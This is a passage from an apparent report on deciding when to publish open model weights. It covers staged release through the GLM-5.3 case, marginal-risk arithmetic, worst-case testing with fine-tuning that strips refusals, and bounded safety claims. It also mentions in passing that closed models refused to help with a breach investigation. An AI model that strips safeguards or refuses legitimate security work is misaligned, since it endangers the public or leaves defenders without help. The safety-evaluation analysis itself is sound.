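The condition for the green zone is the most useful part of the framework because it requires the developer to judge the versions of the model that other people will make. The yellow zone is harder to apply. A developer can keep a model there while controlling access to it, but many of the measures that made the risk tolerable stop working once the developer publishes the weights. The model should therefore have to meet the green condition before its weights are published. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the only responses left in the framework are actions by others, such as hosting platforms and the people who defend computer systems.

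Staged release gives the developer options between keeping a model private and publishing its weights. Access might start with vetted security teams, then widen to a hosted service for everyone, and the developer would release the weights only if the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* adds hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate stage, because the developer keeps the weights and can revoke access. Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models itself, admits that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

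### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI announced the model on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled settings, while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

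*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, with no new pre-training. The company had trained the model to find software flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew faster than expected. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the developer's scores.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% |

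Anyone who relied on the assessment of GLM-5.2 would have missed a doubling in the ability to exploit flaws, which is more dangerous than the ability to find them. GLM-5.3 led the comparison on finding flaws, but the best closed models scored over 76% on exploiting them.

Z.AI published the weights on August 28 and acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a safety review before an organisation offers the model as a service, but only if its annual revenue is above $10 billion. That requirement presumably does not cover Abliteration, the start-up that soon offered a modified version.

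Whether two weeks was long enough depends on what defenders could do in that time. Z.AI had published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects for maintainers to fix, but many repairs would probably take longer than two weeks. People also disagreed about the size of the threat. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would make attacks considerably worse. But British and American government testers had found in July that Kimi K3, another leading open model, achieved the most severe kind of exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. That result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in Z.AI's own tests.

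The example shows that a developer can delay a release to give defenders a head start. It is not an independent test of the framework, which Z.AI helped write and which came out almost three months later.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a way to assess open weights. The method has six steps, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The assessor specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk and the existing defences, gathers evidence of what the release would add, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier research on misuse and found that much of it skipped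 some of these steps.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how to quantify the added risk. The developer estimates how long a harmful project would take, with and without the model, and how many people would be willing to spend that long on it. Suppose a project takes 12 months without the model, and 10 people a year would persist. With the model's safeguards removed, it takes 3 months, and 40 people would persist. With the safeguards working, it takes 10 months, and 12 people would persist. The marginal risk is then 2 attempts a year if the developer hosts the model securely and up to 30 if it publishes the weights.

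The baseline of 10 needs evidence too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes such figures from historical rates and expert judgement. It also describes a check that other assessors could copy, which is to falsify a few of the estimates sent to an expert reviewer and see whether the reviewer objects.

A developer should report the addition as a number of incidents, not a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

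Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling, an open-weight model that was not among the most capable, on marginal risk. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. Neither Inkling nor the fine-tuned versions offered substantially more dangerous help than open models that people could already download, so the company published the weights. The reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding Inkling would have denied an attacker very little.

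This reasoning becomes less sound when every developer uses it, because small increases add up, as with the scores in the gpt-oss example. If each release adds 10% to the existing risk, eight releases more than double it, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.1. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn of this in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" for developers to judge each open release against their previous one. The baseline also rises quickly. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that open models reach the hacking ability of the best closed ones after four to seven months.

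Marginal risk can be small because the existing danger is so great. If two developers each had an independent 90% chance of causing a disaster, the second would raise the total risk only from 90% to 99%. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* objects to the concept for roughly this reason, arguing that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking.

The best reply is to keep measuring marginal risk, but against a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with the technology of a fixed year, such as 2023, from comparisons with the latest models, and finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use. A developer can report both. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that someone must first set a stable limit on total risk. If that limit were 50% above the fixed baseline and each release added 10% to the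 risk of the one before, the fifth release would be the first to exceed it.

A fixed limit on total risk gives every developer a reason to release early, because the risks added by the first four developers leave less room for the fifth. One developer cannot solve this problem alone, so the limit would probably have to come from governments or an industry-wide agreement. Better defences could lower the total risk and make room for later releases.

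### Objections to worst-case testing

Worst-case tests should inform the decision to release open weights even though others would carry out the attack, because the decision is about preventing harm and the developer is the last party able to prevent every copy from spreading. The EU Code reflects the same view by requiring safeguards suited to the way a provider releases its model. Some developers of open weights feel that they are being blamed for what criminals do, since someone else removes the safeguards, supplies the dangerous data and carries out the attack. Both Tse and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that legal responsibility is unsettled.

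It is less fair to attribute a dangerous skill to a release when the attacker's training supplies most of it. An assessor can measure the release's contribution by giving the best existing open model the same malicious training as the new one. If the new model then reaches 40% on a dangerous task and the existing model reaches 38%, the release added about 2 points to what an attacker could already achieve. This takes more work than testing the existing model without the training, but it is a fairer comparison.

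Another complaint is that worst-case testing measures only the harms of openness. Open weights let people keep private data on their own machines, adapt models to neglected languages, and study how models work. Much of the research on weak refusals would have been impossible without them. They also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after leading American models declined to help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also lists as a benefit that no provider can change or withdraw a model its users have downloaded.

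The release decision should also account for the benefits of open weights, which a worst-case test doesn't measure. Open weights should be compared with the next most open option, such as hosted fine-tuning, which would provide many of the same benefits to customers who want to adapt a model but few to a hospital that cannot send data elsewhere. For harms of limited severity, the extra benefits of open weights may well outweigh the extra risk. But those benefits would have to be enormous to justify a substantial rise in the chance of a mass-casualty attack.

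The hardest objection to answer is that worst-case testing has no natural stopping point, because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard and testers can always imagine an attacker with more money. A developer can partly address this by choosing the actor and the budget before testing starts. The budget also has a practical upper limit, which is the cost of getting the same ability another way, such as by training a comparable model. Once an attack costs that much, the release no longer gives the attacker much help.

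Within that limit, testing can stop when further work is unlikely to change the decision. Suppose three successive doublings of the attack budget raise the success rate by 4, 2 and 1 points. If the pattern continues, all further doublings will add about 1 more point in total. The developer can reasonably stop if the danger threshold is 15 points away, but should assume that the model will cross the threshold if it is only 1 point away. A new attack method could break the pattern, which is one reason for a safety margin. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests that researchers record how much each test costs and how much they learn from it, so that developers can choose the least burdensome of several equally effective tests.

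### Writing a safety claim with stated limits

A developer that decides to release should state exactly what it believes the evidence supports. No set of tests could justify the claim "the model is safe", because it covers every revision and never expires. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit them to outside experts. A developer might assume, for example, that it has considered all the relevant threats, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real attack, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify such assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for AI systems that cause harm on their own. A developer should therefore make separate claims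 about these two kinds of risk.

The table sets out an invented claim about misuse for the hosted coding assistant and another for an open-weight model.

| Part of the claim | Hosted assistant | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Fixed identifier, with instructions, tools and filter as recorded on December 1, 2026 | Weights file with a published hash |
| What the developer claims | Customers cannot get it to complete more than 5% of the test attacks | Skilled developers with $10,000 of computing cannot get it to complete more than 35% of the test attacks |
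| Revisions covered | Edits to tone and length; fine-tuning on ordinary code through the developer's service | Fine-tuning on public data, compression, removal of refusals, public scaffolds |
| Revisions not covered | New tools, successors, changes by someone who steals the weights | Training on private hacking data; merging with stronger models released later |
| What ends the claim | The filter is off; a routine test exceeds 5%; six months pass | A public derivative or scaffold exceeds 35%; someone uses a derivative in a serious attack; two years pass |
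| What happens then | The developer withdraws the affected version and reassesses it | The developer warns hosts and defenders, and holds back the successor's weights |

Each figure needs evidence. If the most dangerous copy of the open-weight model completed 24 of 200 test attacks, its success rate is 12%, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 17%. That leaves 18 percentage points for gains from two years of better scaffolds and training methods. The developer can check whether this is enough by retesting older models with current methods. If it isn't, the developer has to weaken the claim or withhold the weights.

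A revision excluded from the claim can still be dangerous. The developer of the open-weight model expects that well-resourced actors might train it on private hacking data, so the developer needs either a separate claim about those actors or a reason to accept the risk. Otherwise, it could justify releasing any model by excluding the dangerous revisions.

The models differ most in the last two rows of the table. The developer can remove the danger when a claim about the hosted assistant lapses, but copies of the open weights remain in use after a claim about them lapses. The evidence at release therefore has to support a claim about open weights for as long as people are likely to use them.

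Somebody must also be able to observe the conditions that end a claim. The developer in the worked average might claim that fewer than 8% of harmful requests succeed, provided tampered copies receive less than 5.5% of those requests. But people who run those copies privately leave no record, so nobody would know when the condition had failed. A claim about the best result a specified attacker can achieve is easier to check, because an outside tester can download the weights and try to disprove it.
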